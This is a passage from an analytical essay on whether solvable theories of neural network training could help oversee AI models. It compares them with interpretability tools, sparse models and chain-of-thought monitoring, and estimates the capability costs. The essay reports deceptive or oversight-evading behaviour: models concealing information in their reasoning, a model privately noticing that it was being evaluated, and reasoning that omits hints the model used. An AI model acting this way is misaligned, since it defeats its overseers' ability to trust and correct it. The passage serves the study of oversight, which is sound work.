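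The developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, including catastrophes that never appeared in a sample. This is still far off, according to the overview, which calls many of the ideas about structure half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

Adding more terms may not always improve the estimates either. Many of the series never formally converge, which starts to matter at high precision, according to a comment on a 2025 progress update by Eric, an ARC researcher.

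### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, published in February 2026 by Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and others, proposes adapting renormalization to the analysis of trained networks, with the aim of making worst-case statements about them. A researcher would choose a set of features, a scale that ranks them from coarse to fine, a behavior to preserve and an acceptable error. The method would return a shorter list of features, ordered by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything else.

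The goal is to guarantee that, if the listed features are held fixed, changes to the discarded ones can alter the chosen behavior by at most a set amount ε. Such a bound would limit how much dangerous behavior could hide in fine detail. For example, a model might conceal information in apparently random words of its written reasoning.

The bound is hard to get because many small effects can add up. Suppose an explanation discards 1,000 features, each of which can shift a refusal score by at most 0.001. If their effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total shift is typically about 0.03 or less. If they all push in the same direction, it can reach 1, enough to turn a refusal into compliance. Assuming independence can be acceptable for an average-case estimate, but a worst-case bound requires showing that the effects can't align this way. In physics, this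 is often possible because interactions are mostly local, but no equivalent property has been established for neural networks.

Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version of the guarantee is a reasonable first goal. They plan to build a toy model whose coarse and fine structure researchers already know, then a general tool that extracts structure at several scales from real models. They warn that the tool may take too much compute to run on the largest models and that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in real ones. They also warn about what physicists call "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the researcher averages away detail but still decisively affect large-scale behavior.

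The proposal's features could come from any trained network, so it does not require weak coupling. Weakly coupled networks could still be a sensible place to test it, because theorists can already calculate some of the terms their approximations leave out.

### The dispute over auditing

Simon and colleagues see a less direct safety benefit in their proposed theory, learning mechanics, which would help mainly by supporting interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology. The theory could establish when common assumptions hold, such as the idea that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and explain how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues add that people will need to oversee AI systems unless they trust those systems to police themselves, and that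 a theory people can read gives them "a foot in the door".

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), an Alignment Forum post, the researcher LawrenceC doubts that this amounts to auditing. LawrenceC writes that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous tool for checking one. LawrenceC also found its practical record weak, because engineers could have worked out its clearest success, hyperparameter scaling, from experiments or simple toy models. A follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, took a more favorable view of mean-field theory but did not argue that it could audit a network.

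The objection applies only partly to Roberts and Yaida. Their formula predicts what a particular network will output on a particular input, which is more than learning mechanics is meant to predict, but it doesn't identify the algorithm behind the output. An overseer would learn that the model will refuse a request, and which training examples contributed, but not whether it refuses because the request is dangerous or because of incidental wording. Comparing predictions for many variants of the request would help, much as testing the model on them would.

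A commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theory has explained so little about the best models because the important complexity lies in the data. The commenter compared networks to materials. Almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the stress at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. Theory has successfully explained generic properties of networks, such as whether signals survive passage through many layers. If safety failures depend on details, as fractures can, a theory of generic properties will not account for them.

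*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* also emphasizes data over architecture. Training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. According to the talk, current alignment methods are mostly ordinary training methods with different data.

LawrenceC was not persuaded that theorists should switch to studying data. Generalization also depends on the network and how it learns, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. And if theories of learning have been of little practical use, it is unclear why a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both kinds of theory.

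Roberts and Yaida's formula takes the training data as given, so an overseer with the full dataset could in principle calculate one output without a theory of data. The overseer would need such a theory to replace the enormous tables with a few summary numbers and to work out which inputs are worth checking.

ARC makes a useful distinction between a model's weights and the world's data. Training has optimized the weights to look good to the model's developers, and possibly to fool them, so overseers should not judge the weights by samples of behavior alone. They can safely sample the world's data, because nothing has optimized it to fool anyone. For example, nobody can calculate how often people ask for homework help, but an overseer can measure it by sampling.

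### Auditing models as they are

Other tools already work on strongly coupled models without a theory of their training. Anthropic had long aimed to explain its networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift toward work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

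Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes the original model's internal activity in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. More accurate reconstructions receive higher rewards.

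Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was under evaluation but its output did not mention this. The theory of weakly coupled networks is least suited to predicting this kind of ability. In a separate benchmark, AI agents using the method could successfully investigate a deliberately misaligned model without its training data, which Roberts and Yaida's formula always requires.

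The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less.

The descriptions come with no error estimate. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly require a description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods. The tool also works only on a trained model, whereas a developer could use a solved theory to foresee problems before training began. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

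## Whether developers could accept the cost

A developer who can already audit ordinary models with other tools would choose weakly coupled training only if the extra safety were worth the lost capability. Nobody has measured either quantity for a large language model. We can still estimate how small the loss would have to be and look at two cases where developers weighed legibility against performance.

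### When a safety gain justifies the loss

Suppose a leading developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a solvable theory would let overseers remove a tenth of that risk. Suppose also that the constrained model might be weak enough for customers to switch to a rival, whose model has a 1.2% risk. If the probability of that switch is q, the expected risk is

0.9% + q × 0.3%

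This is below the original 1% only if q is less than a third. If the theory removed half the risk instead of a tenth, the developer could accept a q of up to 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show that making one company safer can raise the total risk.

If the rival adopted the same constraint, customers would have less reason to switch and the rival's model would become safer too. The developer could also keep q low by using more compute to recover the lost capability. So whether a developer could accept the constraint depends mostly on money and competitors. To decide whether it should, the developer also has to consider how much the theory lowers the risk.

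### Converting a cost penalty into a delay

Suppose a constrained model needs k times as much compute to reach a given capability, and the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of R each year. The constraint then delays the developer by

ln k / ln R years

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a training regime that doubles this cost would delay a developer by about three months. The cost falls fastest for new capabilities, 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later, so the delay would be about two months for a new capability and five for an older one.

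However, this is the cost of running a model, whereas weak coupling would mainly raise the cost of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that running costs can fall faster because hardware improves, companies change their prices, and developers use extra training compute on small models that are cheap to run.

A better rate is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. An earlier estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, was sixfold, with an even wider range. The delays are:

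| Compute penalty k | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 2 years | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 3 years | 21 months |

The table assumes a fixed training budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the most compute-intensive models have used about five times more training compute each year. Combined with a tenfold annual fall in the compute required, this growth is equivalent to R = 50, so a twofold penalty would delay a developer with a growing budget by only about two months.

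The two trends may not be independent, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured efficiency gains came from using more compute, because some innovations help more at larger scale. If so, a developer with a fixed budget would progress more slowly than the middle column suggests.

The formula also assumes that a constrained developer benefits from everyone else's progress. Better training data would probably help a weakly coupled network, but a new architecture or optimizer might not fit the theory. If the constrained approach improved fivefold a year while ordinary training improved tenfold, the penalty would double every year.

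### How much of a lead developers have

These delays can be compared with the lag between proprietary models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a public proprietary model first matched the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

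At a tenfold yearly rate, 93 days of progress corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in training compute. A leading developer that accepted a twofold compute penalty would therefore sell models about as good as one that anyone could download. It might be able to accept a somewhat larger penalty, because companies may have stronger models than those they have released.

The leading companies are closer to each other than to open-weight models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on the same index, so the 2-point gap is roughly a month, or a factor of 1.2 in training compute. Even a 25% compute penalty could have put the leader in second place.

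A company can lose first place and stay in business, since several companies release models that are months behind the best. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that with such small leads, a company would struggle to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of capability. It has to keep improving its models or compete on something else, such as how well they integrate with other products.

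Making up the lost capability with more compute would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If tractable training doubled all of that spending, it would add close to $40 billion a year. The spending grows about fourfold a year, so it would double in six months anyway, but Anthropic's rivals would be spending their own increases on better models.

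When progress is faster, a delay of a given length leaves a developer further behind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a developer with weaker models would also get less help from them with its research, so an initial delay could grow.

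### When the penalty grows with data

The formula treats k as fixed, but the image experiments suggest that it grows with the number of training images. In the dog and horse experiments by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, the scaling exponents were 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel. Ignoring constants, the kernel therefore needs P^1.44 images to match a network trained on P, or P^0.44 times as many. That is about 58 times as many when the network has 10,000 images and 445 times as many when it has a million.

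The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. If this scaling held for language models and compute grew in proportion to data, the penalty would grow by half each year. At a tenfold yearly rate of progress, the delay would grow by about two months each year.

Staircase functions, in which each term builds on the one before, are a much worse case for kernel methods. With 100 inputs and D terms, a network that learns features needs about 100 examples, while a kernel method needs about 100^D. Each extra term multiplies the kernel method's data requirement by 100 and adds two years to the calculated delay. The formula gives 18 years for ten terms, but this number has no practical meaning because the kernel method would need 10²⁰ examples. The largest training sets contain trillions of data points, and better software cannot supply the missing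 data.

A developer who froze the features might therefore reach most capabilities a few months late and never reach others. A weakly coupled network would learn some features, so the penalty should grow more slowly, but no experiment has shown how much more slowly.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tested another kind of training that sacrifices performance to make models easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which made it easier to trace how the model performed a task.

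The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making its answers worse. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

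Gao and colleagues understood one circuit well enough to predict when it would fail. The model computed how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and produce a wrong answer. It did, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Theory-based oversight is supposed to provide this kind of prediction, but this one came from examining a trained network rather than solving its training analytically.

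Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable capability. At R = 10 in the table above, that is a delay of two to three years, and users would keep paying the higher running cost. Gao and colleagues conclude that training frontier models this way is infeasible. Larger sparse models offered a better tradeoff between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still described compute and scale as obstacles.

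Gao and colleagues suggest uses for the method that need less compute. Researchers could build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They could also train a sparse model to match a dense model's computations on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model changed the dense model's answers as expected.

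Follow-up work has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on ordinary English text, gives four lines of evidence that the method for extracting circuits produces unfaithful ones, which can give the right answers without showing how the full model reaches them.

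### Readable chains of thought

Developers have had to give up much less to preserve readable reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a fragile opportunity. They warned that further training could make the reasoning less readable, and that models with new architectures might reason without producing text. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can follow the reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy models.

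In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability and found that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. They also described a tradeoff they called a monitorability tax. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run.

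This precedent is only partly encouraging for weak coupling. Models already reasoned in text because that improved their performance, so following the 2025 proposal mainly meant preserving something useful. A developer who adopted weak coupling would have to give up performance before knowing whether the theory worked. A company can also reverse the monitorability tax at any time by switching to the larger model, whereas its choice of parameterization lasts for a whole training run.

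Readable reasoning can also mislead. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers do nothing to obscure it, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 depend on it less.

### Agreements, false assurance and better uses of the effort

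If competition prevents a company from adopting a more tractable training method alone, an agreement among companies might help. But if the method required ten times as much compute for the same capability, an outsider with a tenth of the members' compute could match them immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments that try to limit dangerous training by monitoring large computing clusters. It cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so dangerous training could eventually move to clusters too small to monitor. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an existing capability with less compute.

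No source proposes an agreement on weak coupling, but an inspector could at least check compliance with one by using the starting weights, the final weights and a few hundred inputs to measure how far the kernel had moved. The developer would have to prove that it had supplied the real starting weights, perhaps by committing to them before training.

A second objection is false assurance. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and the dispute over sparse circuits is an example. A theory with a stated error could presumably cause the same problem. A company might test a model less because its calculated behavior looked safe, even though the calculation was accurate only for typical inputs. The theory would then improve safety only if it reduced risk by more than the skipped tests would have.

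Barez and colleagues also list opportunity costs, and the delay calculation gives a way to compare them. If weak coupling delays a developer by three months, the developer could instead train the more capable model and spend three months testing it before release. Weak coupling is the better choice only if the theory lowers risk by more than the testing would. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, which would also have to account for the stronger model's additional dangers.

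### Agreeing early, or constraining one component

Developers may also be able to accept the loss in capability, though the reasons for thinking so are inferences rather than arguments from the physicists. One is that a constraint is easiest to accept before developers have built their methods around the alternative. In the dog and horse experiments, the infinite-width kernel did at least as well as the network on small datasets, so its disadvantage began near zero and grew with scale. Korbak and colleagues likewise made their request while readable reasoning was still the normal way for models to solve hard problems. That stage has probably passed for large-scale pretraining, but it may not have passed for new kinds of model that developers still train on little data.

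Developers could also constrain only part of a system. If a component uses a fraction w of the total compute and the constraint makes it k times as expensive, total compute rises by a factor of

1 + w(k − 1)

If a component uses 1% of the compute, a tenfold penalty on it raises total compute by 9%, which is about two weeks of progress at R = 10. Even a hundredfold penalty, the low end of the range for sparse models, would roughly double the total.

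*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* already describes a partial version for sparse models, with a sparse core and a dense output layer, which keeps more capability than a fully sparse model. For weak coupling, the obvious candidates are a short fine-tuning stage and a classifier that screens for dangerous requests. A classifier needs only one or two outputs and can learn from a fixed list of a few thousand examples, so the tables in Roberts and Yaida's formula would be far smaller than for a language model. If the classifier uses features from a pretrained model, it doesn't need to learn many of its own.

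The classifier would have to recognize dangerous requests written by people trying to get past it. A developer could test this by training one constrained and one ordinary classifier on the same data and comparing how many attacks each misses. The constrained classifier would be worth using if it missed about as many attacks as the ordinary one and the theory predicted which ones it would miss. Whatever the result, the language model behind the classifier would be no easier to predict.
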